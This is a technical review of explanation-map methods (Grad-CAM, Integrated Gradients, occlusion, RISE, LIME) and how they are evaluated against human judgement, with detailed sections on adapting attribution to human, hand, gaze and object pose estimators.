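# Evaluating explanations of image classifiers and pose estimators against human judgement

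## What explanation methods show and what people can judge

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced afterwards without changing the model. Such explanations are needed because a deep network uses millions of learned numbers to turn an image into an answer, and nobody can tell the reasons for the answer by reading those numbers. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) describes the usual remedy as highlighting the features that mattered for a prediction, such as words in a text or pixels in a picture. For vision models, the result is normally an explanation map, which is the size of the image and scores each pixel or region by its importance to the output. It is also called a saliency map, an attribution map or a heat map.

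Researchers make such maps for image classifiers, which name what a photograph shows, and for pose estimators, which locate the joints of a body or hand, or find the position and orientation of an object. Because the maps are meant for people, researchers also test them on people. They have often done this for classifiers but rarely for pose estimators, so most evidence about how people judge explanation maps comes from classification.

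### One photograph, two models

Given a photograph of a woman serving at tennis, a classifier returns one number for each class in its vocabulary, perhaps a high one for "racket" and lower ones for "tennis ball" and "umbrella". These raw numbers are the class scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The decoder is the fixed last step that turns a network's raw numbers into its prediction, here by picking the class with the highest score. The explanation target is the single number that an explanation method explains. The obvious target for explaining why the classifier predicted "racket" is the score for "racket".

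For the same photograph, a pose estimator returns the positions of keypoints, which are named points such as the left elbow or right wrist. The raw output behind those positions comes in several forms, and the differences matter when explaining it.

Many models produce a heatmap for each joint, a grid in which every cell holds the likelihood that the joint lies there. *RSPose* (2025) writes the whole output as a block of height × width × number of keypoints. In training, the model learns to reproduce a small Gaussian bump centred on the true position, and in use a decoder reads off the peak. The grid can be a good deal coarser than the picture. The model in *6D Pose Estimation via Keypoint Heatmap Regression with RGB-D Residual Neural Networks* (2026) takes images of 256 × 256 pixels and returns 50 heatmaps of 64 × 64. (The shared name is unlucky. This kind of heatmap is a prediction, and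 an explanation map is a claim about where a prediction came from.)

Other models skip the grid and return two coordinates for each joint directly. DeepPose, an early deep-learning system, worked this way, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a current real-time model that still does. According to *ER-Pose* (2026), researchers have generally considered heatmaps more accurate because, unlike a pair of coordinates alone, they can express uncertainty about a joint's location. Newer coordinate models, including YOLO26, are trained with an objective that treats each coordinate as uncertain, to recover some of that advantage.

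An object pose estimator predicts where an object, such as a mug on a table, is and which way it is turned. The position takes three numbers, and the rotation can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix, three angles or four numbers called a quaternion. Some networks output the rotation directly, while others first locate keypoints on the object, which are then used to calculate the rotation geometrically. Human pose models can also predict rotations. *PyCAT4* (2025) separates models that regress joint locations from models that regress the parameters of a body model, and in common body models those parameters include the rotation of each joint.

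Explaining a pose starts with choosing which quantity to explain, because none of these outputs provides a single number as a class score does. This choice is rarely necessary in classification.

### From a class score to a map

There are two kinds of standard explanation method. One kind works backwards through the network to compute gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel or internal value changed slightly. The other kind alters the image and measures how the score changes, without using the network's internal values.

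Grad-CAM belongs to the first family. In a convolutional network, each late layer holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps. Each of them responds to some visual pattern and keeps a rough record of where in the image the pattern occurred. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaning and location. Write $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ before the softmax, and $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$. The method first gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the score over its $Z$ cells:

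$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c \big/ \partial A^k_{ij}$$

It then adds the feature maps together using those weights and sets every negative value to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

The second step keeps only the locations that count as evidence for the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, maps sometimes also highlighted other objects in the scene. The resulting map is the same size as the feature maps, which is 14 × 14 cells for the widely used classifier VGG-16, and software then enlarges it to cover the photograph. At this resolution the map can locate a racket but is far too coarse to locate its strings. Versions for pose estimation are possible because $y^c$ can be any differentiable output of the network, not only a class score.

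Integrated Gradients also uses gradients but takes them all the way back to the pixels. A plain gradient has a known defect, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives $x$ no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. Their remedy is to start from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, fade it gradually into the real image $x$, and add up the gradients of the model's output $F$ along the way:

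$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy example the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope of one half, times the distance of 2, gives $x$ a credit of 1, the full change in output. In general, the credits of all pixels add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check this sum.

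When the baseline is black, a black pixel in the photograph gets no credit, however heavily the model relies on it, because the pixel equals its baseline and the first factor is zero. Dark hair or a black racket handle can disappear from the map for this reason alone.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a short list of reasonable requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since given four sets of axioms that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients satisfies. Such proofs establish which formula meets which requirements, but not whether a person learns anything from the map.

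Occlusion is the oldest method in the second family. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the model's answer became "tennis ball". Plotting the probability at each position gives the map. Occlusion is easy to understand, but it can miss redundant evidence. If a racket and a ball are each enough to keep the score for a tennis scene high, covering one at a time changes the score little, and the map highlights neither.

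*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many parts of the image at once. A program draws a 7 × 7 grid, keeps each cell with probability one half, smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and darkens the photograph where cells were dropped. It repeats this thousands of times and records the class score each time. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's value in the resulting map as the mean prediction over the masked images in which that pixel was kept. In one example from *RISE*, a classifier also reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Because the masks are a random sample, some maps are noisy, especially when objects differ in size.

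LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also hides parts at random but fits a small model to the results. It proceeds as follows:

1. A standard algorithm cuts the photograph into superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels of similar colour.
2. The program makes many copies of the photograph with random sets of superpixels greyed out, and runs the classifier on each.
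3. It fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which superpixels are present, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. The user sees the few superpixels with the largest positive values.

The linear model only has to be right near this one photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that it can still fail if the classifier is strongly non-linear there. They also note that some reasons for a prediction don't correspond to any particular part of the image. For example, no set of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

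The methods differ widely in what they require of the model and how much computation they need. The run counts for the last three come from Petsiuk and colleagues' experiments on 224 × 224 pixel images.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Work for one map | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | One cell of the feature map |
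| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at the pixels | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | One pixel |
| Occlusion | Scores only | 441 runs, for a 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time | Roughly the size of the square |
| LIME | Scores only | 1,000 runs | One superpixel |
| RISE | Scores only | 4,000 runs for VGG-16, 8,000 for ResNet50 | Soft blobs from a 7 × 7 grid |

These methods produce different maps for the same photograph and the same score. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) observe in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that there is also no "perfect" map to compare them with. For these reasons, there is a large literature on how to evaluate the methods.

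### Concepts and prototypes

A map shows which part of an image mattered to the network, but the viewer has to work out which pattern in that part was responsible. If the map highlights the head of a racket, the reason might be its oval outline, the grid of strings or the hand next to it. Concept-based explanations try to name the pattern. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) cuts up many images of one class, groups the pieces that the network represents in similar ways, and estimates how much each group, such as stripes, raises the class score. ACE is post-hoc, meaning that it works on an existing network.

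Prototype-based explanations justify an answer by showing that patches of the image resemble patches from known examples. In ProtoPNet, the best-known model of this type, the comparison is part of the classifier. The network learns a set of prototype patches during training and calculates its class scores from how closely parts of the new image match them. Its explanations are therefore built in rather than post-hoc. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reports a survey that compared ACE, ProtoPNet and RISE. The comparison is a reasonable test of what people like to look at, but ProtoPNet includes its own classifier, so a difference in preference may reflect a difference between models.

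Explanations built into a model also need to be checked for accuracy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that calling a language model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same checking as any other. They use the example of attention, a model component that many researchers took as an explanation until later work cast doubt on it.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

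People who call an explanation good may mean that it is faithful, plausible or useful. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model actually used. Plausibility is how well it fits what people think is the right evidence. Usefulness is how much it helps people with tasks such as predicting the model's output or spotting its errors.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that an explanation can be faithful to a classifier while highlighting the wrong evidence. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. An explanation map for one of its "wolf" predictions highlights the snow. The map is faithful because the classifier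 used the snow, even though snow is plainly the wrong evidence for a wolf. The map would receive a low score under a scheme that rewards maps for highlighting the animal.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course ten predictions from an image classifier, first without explanations and then with them. After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25. The sample is small, and every student saw the same images twice in the same order, so some of the change may come from a second look. But a second look alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 12 to 25.

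The opposite combination, a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its prediction, is more worrying. Such an explanation does more harm the more convincing it is. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its predictions. More generally, any link between how sensible an explanation looks and how often the model is right will help users, regardless of how the model works.

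The deletion test, the usual check on faithfulness, does not use human judgement. It removes pixels from the image in the order of importance given by the map, starting with the most important, and measures how much the output changes. If the class score drops quickly, the map probably highlights pixels that the model relied on, although removing pixels can itself disturb the model.

For usefulness, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, offer a definition with a number attached. People study a set of images with the model's answers, some with explanations and some without, and then predict the model's answers on new images with no explanation in view. The score is a ratio:

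$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}$$

If people correctly predict 60% of the model's answers without explanations and 75% with them, the utility is 75/60, or 1.25. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even when the model is wrong about the picture, so the measure works equally well for good and bad classifiers.

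### Who does the judging, and how

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and in what task, and most later work has kept this scheme.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real experts on a real task: doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation, for instance. It tests the thing that matters and costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding yardstick, namely how much an explanation written by a human would have helped.
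- Human-grounded evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people at all and relies on a formal stand-in for quality. The deletion test is one.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the last level most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or measure in question. Researchers have not waited for that validation before using automatic measures, which Stefanowski describes as the dominant approach. Stefanowski also cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI, in which only 5% focused explicitly on evaluating the methods in any depth.

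When people do take part, they supply three kinds of evidence. The first is marked regions. Participants outline an object, click on the parts that matter or look at the picture while a camera records their eye movements. The researcher then measures how much the explanation map overlaps with the result, which is called the human reference. This overlap measures plausibility, and a map that accurately shows what the classifier used can score poorly on it. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road under it. A map that correctly includes the road scores lower when compared with a box drawn around the car.

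The second kind is ratings, in which people say which explanation they prefer, how clear it is or how much they trust the model after seeing it. Ratings are easy to collect and show what people find convincing. They cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to the model because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

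The third is performance on a task, which bears on usefulness. The participant predicts the model's output, or decides whether to accept it, and the researcher counts the correct answers. Besides a group that sees no explanation, a careful study needs a group that sees a control explanation, because any coloured overlay might make people look harder at the pictures. Colin and colleagues used a map of what stands out visually in the image, computed without reference to the classifier. Counting correct predictions is simple for a classifier, because the predicted class either matches the model's answer or does not. A participant who predicts where a pose estimator will place an elbow will be off by some distance, so the researcher has to decide how close is close enough.

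## Adapting explanation methods from class scores to poses

A researcher must reduce a pose to a single number before a method such as Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients can explain it. The choice of number changes the resulting explanation map, even for the same model and photograph.

### Why a pose has no obvious target

Suppose a model places a tennis player's left elbow 140 pixels from the left edge of a photograph. The simplest target for an explanation is the coordinate itself, 140. Integrated Gradients would then compare 140 with the coordinate that the model returns for a black image and divide the difference among the pixels. The resulting map would explain why the model places the elbow at 140 rather than at the coordinate for the black image, which hardly anyone wants to know.

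Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, trace the problem to regression's lack of a natural reference point. A classifier's decision boundary provides one, so explaining "cat" means explaining why the answer was "cat" and not "no cat". When a model predicts a continuous quantity, the person asking for an explanation has to specify what to compare the prediction with. In their example, an auction receives bids of 1,100 and 900. Each bidder deserves about half the credit for the selling price if it is measured from zero, but only the first deserves any if it is measured from the seller's base price of 1,000. They therefore advise against applying classification methods unchanged to models that predict quantities.

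For the elbow, a well-posed question would be why the model places it at 140 rather than at 95, where the other elbow is. But someone would have to supply such a comparison for every joint. Explaining the height of a heatmap's peak seems easier because it resembles a class score, but that height measures how confident the model is. Coordinate models also have no peak, so the two kinds of model could not be compared this way.

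Some researchers have avoided the problem by treating pose estimation as classification. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for Relative Pose Estimation of a Non-Cooperative Spacecraft* (2021) classifies thermal images of a spacecraft by camera viewpoint, so ordinary Grad-CAM applies. The resulting prediction is cruder and omits the camera's roll angle and the spacecraft's position.

Other methods explain the model's error. *PoseNet* (2015) describes a network that works out where a camera was from a single photograph. The paper includes maps of how strongly each pixel affects the training loss, the measure of error that the network learns to reduce. Windows and spires stood out most, but the network was also sensitive to large plain patches of road, grass and sky. *It's Written All Over Your Face* (2016) reports how much a gaze estimator's accuracy fell when part of the face was altered.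 The eyes mattered most when the person looked straight ahead, and other parts of the face gained importance at more extreme angles. Both approaches need the right answer to calculate the error.

Object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around objects, raise a similar problem. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) extended the random masks of RISE to detectors by scoring how closely the detections on each masked image match one chosen detection. The score combines the overlap of the boxes, the similarity of the class scores and the detector's confidence that an object is there. The chosen detection can be the model's own or the correct one, as *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) points out, and the same choice arises for poses.

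### PoseIG

*Analyzing and Diagnosing Pose Estimation with Attributions* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) chose the correct answer. Its method, PoseIG, adapts Integrated Gradients to body and hand joints.

It first converts every model's output into joint coordinates. A heatmap model normally reads off the highest cell, an operation with no useful gradient, so PoseIG takes a weighted average of all positions $p$ instead, in which cells with a high heatmap value $h_p$ dominate:

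$$\hat J = \sum_p \frac{e^{\beta h_p}}{\sum_{p'} e^{\beta h_{p'}}}\,p$$

This "soft-argmax" stays close to the peak when the heatmap has only one. If there are two peaks, say at the knee and the ankle, the average can fall between them.

The explanation target for joint $k$ then measures how close the predicted position $\hat J_k$ is to the true position $J_k$:

$$S_k = e^{-c\,\lVert \hat J_k - J_k\rVert^2}, \qquad c = 0.3$$

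The target is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls to 0.74 at a distance of one unit, 0.30 at two and 0.07 at three. He and colleagues show that changing the output space or the value of $c$ changes the map for the same model, so they fix both before comparing models.

The baseline also differs from the usual black image. In an extreme test, He and colleagues painted a person entirely black or entirely white. With a baseline of one solid colour, the maps overlooked pixels of that colour and favoured pixels of the opposite one. PoseIG therefore starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, made with a Gaussian blur of standard deviation 19, and sharpens it step by step. With $\tilde x$ for the blurred copy and $\gamma(\alpha)$ for the picture at stage $\alpha$, the map is

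$$G = (x-\tilde x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_k\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

Blurring suits pose estimation because outlines and edges carry much of the information. But it changes almost nothing in the middle of a wide, evenly coloured area, so the first factor is near zero and the area gets little credit. If a model relied on plain surfaces, as PoseNet did, the explanation would understate that reliance. The formula also multiplies by the total difference between the two pictures, although a pixel changes unevenly as the picture sharpens. The credits therefore need not add up to the change in the target, and users lose the check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended.

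Three indices summarise each map, so that researchers can compare models over many images.

- The foreground index is the average credit of a pixel on the body or hand, divided by the average over the whole picture. If a person fills 30% of the picture and receives 60% of the credit, the index is 2. An evenly spread map scores 1.
- The locality index makes the same comparison for pixels within a few pixels of a joint, with the nearest ones weighted most. It can also measure how much of the credit for one joint, such as the ankle, lies around another, such as the knee.
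- The diffusion index is 100 × (1 − the Gini coefficient of the credits), where the Gini coefficient is the usual measure of income inequality. A map that gives every pixel the same credit scores 100, and one that gives all the credit to a few pixels scores close to 0.

He and colleagues interpret the diffusion index as a sign of how local or global a model's evidence is. Strictly, the index measures only how unequal a map's pixel values are, so shuffling the pixels would not change it. Two small bright spots get the same low score whether they are side by side or at opposite corners.

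### Models, checks and findings

The experiments covered six body models on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 17 marked keypoints per person, and four hand models on FreiHand, which has 21 joints per hand in three dimensions. Four of the body models learn heatmaps directly, one learns them indirectly through the final coordinates, and one predicts coordinates without a heatmap. He and colleagues computed the indices on the 300 samples per dataset where performance differed most, so the averages describe these images better than typical ones.

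They checked the maps in two ways, both on a single body model. First, they replaced the learned numbers in its 54 convolutional layers with random ones, nine layers at a time. The foreground index fell from 1.38 after the first nine layers to 0.88 after all 54, so the maps depend on what the model has learned. Second, they replaced the pixels the map credited most. The joint's error changed 1.6 to 5.2 times as much as when they chose the pixels after scattering the same credits at random, depending on the joint and on what replaced the pixels.

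The maps differ by joint in a plausible way. More of the credit lies close to the joint for wrists and ankles than for hips and shoulders. (The main paper and its supplement contradict each other on whether the diffusion index falls or rises towards the ends of the limbs, but their texts agree on the locality index.) For models trained directly on heatmaps, more of the credit lay around the joint than for the other two kinds. Those two were more accurate on hidden joints and drew more on the rest of the body, which fits the idea that a hidden knee has to be inferred from elsewhere.

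The most practical finding is that, in hand models that predict two-dimensional positions, the knuckles at the base of the fingers had the lowest error of any joints, yet their maps had the lowest foreground index. He and colleagues counted predictions that were in the most accurate quarter but whose maps were in the quarter with the least credit on the hand. These made up 7.4% of predictions for knuckles overall, 16.3% for the middle finger's knuckle alone and 2.7% for other joints.

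The likely cause was a routine step in preparing the training images. Most systems cut out the hand first and then shift or rotate the cut-out, which leaves black borders. Since the knuckles tend to lie near the centre of the picture, a network can estimate their position from the borders alone. He and colleagues tested this with images whose cut-outs they had shifted and rescaled, and the mean error for knuckles rose from 12.5 to 43.9. When they retrained the model on images that were shifted or rotated before the hand was cut out, the error rose only from 12.6 to 12.9. Randomly shifting the cut-out during training worked equally well.

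This is good evidence that the model had a shortcut, because a prediction derived from the maps held up in an independent test. It is weaker evidence that the shortcut was specific to knuckles, because the error for the other joints also rose on the altered images, from 15.2 to 41.0, and the average foreground index was nearly the same for knuckles (1.75) as for the other joints (1.81).

The other finding concerns keypoint inversion, in which a model puts one joint where another belongs, such as the left ankle on the left knee. Inversion accounted for about one in six of the errors larger than 10 pixels in a standard heatmap model. For pairs of joints that the model confused, the map for the first joint had unusually high credit around the second. He and colleagues added a small network that refines the heatmaps using the connections between joints. The model then placed a joint on the next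 one up the limb 69% less often and made the reverse mistake half as often. But it confused left and right 12% more often, and the locality index for those pairs also rose slightly.

### When the prediction is wrong

Because its target contains the true joint, PoseIG explains how close the model came to the right answer, and not why it gave the answer it did. For an accurate prediction the difference hardly matters, so the knuckle finding is safe. For an ankle placed on a knee it matters a good deal, as the gradient of the target shows:

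$$\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i} = -2c\,S_k\,\big(\hat J_k-J_k\big)\cdot\frac{\partial \hat J_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The dot product counts only movement towards or away from the true ankle, so a pixel that pushes the prediction sideways gets no credit, however strong its effect. The factor $S_k$ also shrinks very fast with distance, to about $10^{-13}$ at 10 units. When the prediction is badly wrong, the map therefore depends mostly on the stages of blurring at which the prediction was nearest the truth, and the final, sharp photograph may contribute almost nothing.

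This complicates the finding on inversion. High credit around the knee means that pixels there affected the distance to the true ankle. We can reasonably infer that the model mistook the knee for the ankle, but the map doesn't show this directly. He and colleagues also report a low locality index for predictions with large errors. That result needs similarly careful interpretation, because both the target and the index refer to the true position.

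An alternative is to replace $J_k$ with the model's own final prediction and hold it fixed, as the detector method allows. The target then reaches 1 on the actual photograph, and the map shows which pixels led the model to predict that location, whether or not it is correct. This works with a gradual path or with masks but not with a plain gradient, because the difference $\hat J_k - J_k$ is zero at the photograph itself. It would also remove PoseIG's need for an annotated image, which a developer with a test set has but someone deciding whether to trust a pose on a new photograph does not. Because PoseIG uses the annotation, a participant in a study would also see a map computed partly from the correct joint position.

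### Directions, rotations and the decoder

Gaze estimators and many object pose estimators raise a different difficulty because their decoders discard some of the raw output. A gaze network may output a vector of three numbers, which the decoder divides by its length to get a direction, so doubling all three numbers leaves the direction unchanged. Rotation networks often output four or six numbers for a rotation, which has only three degrees of freedom.

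Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, show that a common target, the sum of the raw coordinates, gives credit for changes that the decoder discards. A two-dimensional example makes the point. Let the raw output be (3, 4), and suppose that only its direction counts. Two inputs each change it by an amount of length 1:

| | Change in raw output | Change in coordinate sum | Change in direction (first order) |
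|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 0 |
| Input B | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0.2 radians |

Input A lengthens the output to (3.6, 4.8) without changing its direction. Input B moves the output by 1 at right angles to its direction. Since the original output has length 5, this turns it by about 1/5 of a radian, or 11 degrees. A map based on the sum gives A seven times as much credit as B, although only B affects the prediction.

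The remedy is to carry each change through the decoder before measuring it. If $z$ is the raw output and $p = z/\lVert z\rVert$ its direction, a small change $\delta$ in $z$ changes the direction by

$$\frac{1}{\lVert z\rVert}\big(\delta - (p\cdot\delta)\,p\big)$$

The formula removes the part of the change that lies along $p$ and divides the rest by the length. For input A, nothing remains.

Some networks normalise their own output, which fixes its length, but the sum of the coordinates still fails as a target. If the output is (0.71, 0.71), a slight turn raises one coordinate by as much as it lowers the other. The sum stays the same, so the inputs responsible get no credit. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that every smooth single-number target has at least two points with this problem at any given output length. Their method, the full differential, therefore keeps the whole change in the output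 as a vector and uses the vector's size as the credit. This takes one backward pass per raw coordinate.

The approach requires no true pose, so it applies equally to right and wrong predictions. PoseIG's target depends only on the decoded joint position, so it ignores whatever the soft-argmax discards. But because the target is a single number, it misses sideways movement.

Angles cause further trouble because they wrap around. If a clock-reading model's answer changes from 23:50 to 00:10, it has moved by 20 minutes, but subtraction gives 23 hours and 40 minutes. LIME would fit its linear model to that false jump. Bin Zaqy and Bent avoid this by fitting the sine and cosine of the angle separately and combining the results. Integrated Gradients has to add up changes in the angle itself all along the path. If it corrects the credits only at the end, inputs that change only the length, not the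 angle, can still receive credit.

### How much the decoder matters in practice

Bin Zaqy and Bent measured this problem on images built so that the right answer was known. Each image had two halves, processed by separate branches of the network. One half determined the direction of the raw output and the other only its length, so any credit assigned to the second half is an error. A version of Grad-CAM that does not account for the decoder assigned 72% of its credit to the second half when the output was a direction in space, about half when it was an angle, and about a quarter when it was a rotation. The decoder-aware version assigned less than 0.1% in every case.

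The 72% comes from only 30 test images and a setup designed to be close to a worst case. The target measured the size of the whole raw change, not the coordinate sum. When one network processed both halves together, the difference between the Grad-CAM versions almost vanished. In 35 further runs, features of the first half were gradually mixed into the branch that computes the length, and the advantage of the decoder-aware maps shrank by 38% over the range tested.

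Nobody knows which pixels matter in real images, so the explanations were evaluated with the deletion test, by measuring how far the predicted pose turned. Larger numbers are better, and each comes from five training runs per model.

| Task | Share of pixels deleted | Coordinate sum | Full differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 10% | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Gaze | Average of 10% to 90% | 8.0° | 9.1° |
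| Object rotation, four raw numbers | Average of 10% to 90% | 47.8° | 56.6° |
| Object rotation, six raw numbers | Average of 10% to 90% | 48.9° | 63.0° |

The first row shows a gain of 44%, on 2,996 images of one person. The gain shrank as more pixels were removed, and beyond 80% the coordinate sum was slightly ahead. The last row, a gain of 14.1 degrees, is the most informative because that experiment also tested a third target, the sum of the entries of the final rotation matrix. This sum ignores everything the decoder discards, yet it scored only 49.2 degrees, so nearly all the gain came from keeping every direction of movement rather than from ignoring what the decoder discards.

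Other results were mixed. For rotations written as four numbers, LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, did as well with the plain coordinate sum as with the decoder-aware target, and the advantage of decoder-aware Grad-CAM was inconclusive on a larger network. In a task of telling the time of day from photographs of plants, decoder-aware Grad-CAM beat the ordinary version on two networks and lost on two. Integrated Gradients beat every version of Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on that task, with or without the correction. For gaze, occlusion with a grid of black squares moved the prediction further than decoder-aware Grad-CAM at every level of deletion, although the comparison used only one trained network. A better target helps, but the choice of explanation method can matter more.

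### Object pose and a biased background

In *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* (2023), Govi, Sapienza and colleagues had earlier adapted Grad-CAM to rotations in a simpler way. They studied EfficientPose, a network that finds objects in a photograph and estimates their position and rotation.

For a rotation, the sign of a gradient only shows which way the object would turn, so Govi and colleagues changed the two steps of Grad-CAM in which signs matter. They replaced the average of the gradients with the square root of the sum of their squares, so that positive and negative gradients would not cancel out, and they took absolute values in the final step instead of removing negative values. They also had to combine the feature maps of three layers, because the network's structure gave no clear reason to prefer one.

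Bin Zaqy and Bent attribute that last difficulty to the decoder. Their account fits EfficientPose poorly, because the model represents a rotation with three numbers and a rotation has three degrees of freedom, so a decoder has almost nothing to discard.

The photographs came from Linemod, a standard collection in which each object stands on a board surrounded by printed black-and-white markers. The dataset's creators used the markers to calculate the true pose, but the markers are also visible to the network. For a toy ape, the rotation map covered the markers as well as the ape, while a simpler gradient map for the network's object classification stayed mostly on the ape. For a glue bottle, the rotation map fell on the markers and missed the bottle.

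To test whether the network relied on the markers, Govi and colleagues covered them with black squares. They trained separate networks with and without the markers and tested each on both kinds of image. They counted a pose as correct if the object's points were off by less than a tenth of its diameter on average, with a more lenient distance for the symmetrical glue bottle.

| Object | Trained with markers, tested with | Trained with markers, tested without | Trained without markers, tested without | Trained without markers, tested with |
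|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | 87.7% | 1.6% | 88.5% | 0% |
| Can | 98.5% | 3.2% | 99.2% | 16.7% |
| Glue | 100% | 30.3% | 100% | 40.8% |

The collapse in the third column shows that accuracy on Linemod depends on the surroundings. It doesn't prove that the networks read the pose off the markers, because the large black square was new to them and could have confused them by itself. Networks trained without markers also failed when the markers came back, as the last column shows, which supports this caution. Govi and colleagues suspect that those networks had learned to use the edges of the black square. Those networks' maps for the ape still fell on other objects in the background rather than the ape. Some maps for the masked images were blank, so the method can fail on the images a developer would most want explained.

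A map for one photograph cannot show which features of an object a network relies on across all viewpoints. Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2025), in *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, investigate these features without explaining any particular image. They freeze a pose estimator for one spacecraft and train a second network to draw the spacecraft in any requested pose, until the estimator can recover that pose from the drawing. The explanation target is the difference between the requested and estimated poses, so this stage needs no annotated photographs. After about half an hour of training, the drawings consisted mainly of structural edges and asymmetrical parts such as antennas and sun sensors. Those features were enough for an accurate estimate, although the estimator may use others on real images.

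### Joints as players in a game

A map also leaves out how joints depend on one another, a difficulty that Semov (2025) ran into when analysing cricket shots in *Adapting Explainable AI methods for multi-target tasks*. Qiu, Li et al. (2024) set out to explain this dependence in *XPose*, which they present as the first work of its kind for multi-person pose estimation. Govi et al. and He et al. had made similar claims for their own methods the year before, which indicates how thin and scattered this literature is.

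XPose uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payoff among players. Each player's share is the average amount they add to the payoff when they join the game, taken over every order in which the players could join. In XPose, each player is a keypoint, and the payoff is how accurately the model locates the joint under study. A keypoint is absent when a mask covers the image around it. The Shapley value of the wrist for the elbow is thus how much uncovering the wrist improves the model's accuracy on the elbow, on average.

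Seventeen keypoints give 131,072 combinations of covered and uncovered joints, so Qiu and colleagues sort the keypoints into five groups: the head, two arms and two legs. They calculate ordinary Shapley values within each group, then treat whole groups as players to measure how much one group influences another. This takes at most 96 combinations: 32 for the five keypoints of the head, 8 for each of the four limbs and 32 for the groups. The shortcut is sound only if joints in different groups barely affect one another.

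Pose estimators mostly locate the keypoints of the head and each limb without relying on the rest of the body. The head supplies 96% of the credit for locating its own keypoints, and each arm supplies 83%. Within an arm, the shoulder depends mostly on its own surroundings (74%), while the elbow gets half of its credit from itself and a quarter each from the shoulder and the wrist. The legs are an exception, as each gets 16% to 18% of its credit from the other. Qiu and colleagues think this is because legs often overlap in photographs, so a mask over one knee also hides part of the other.

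The agreement with anatomy is partly to be expected, because the rule for forming the groups already took into account which joints are physically connected. The measurements made before grouping are better evidence. Covering the left wrist lowered accuracy on the left elbow by 6.0 points and covering the left shoulder lowered it by 4.8, but covering either knee lowered it by 0.4 or less.

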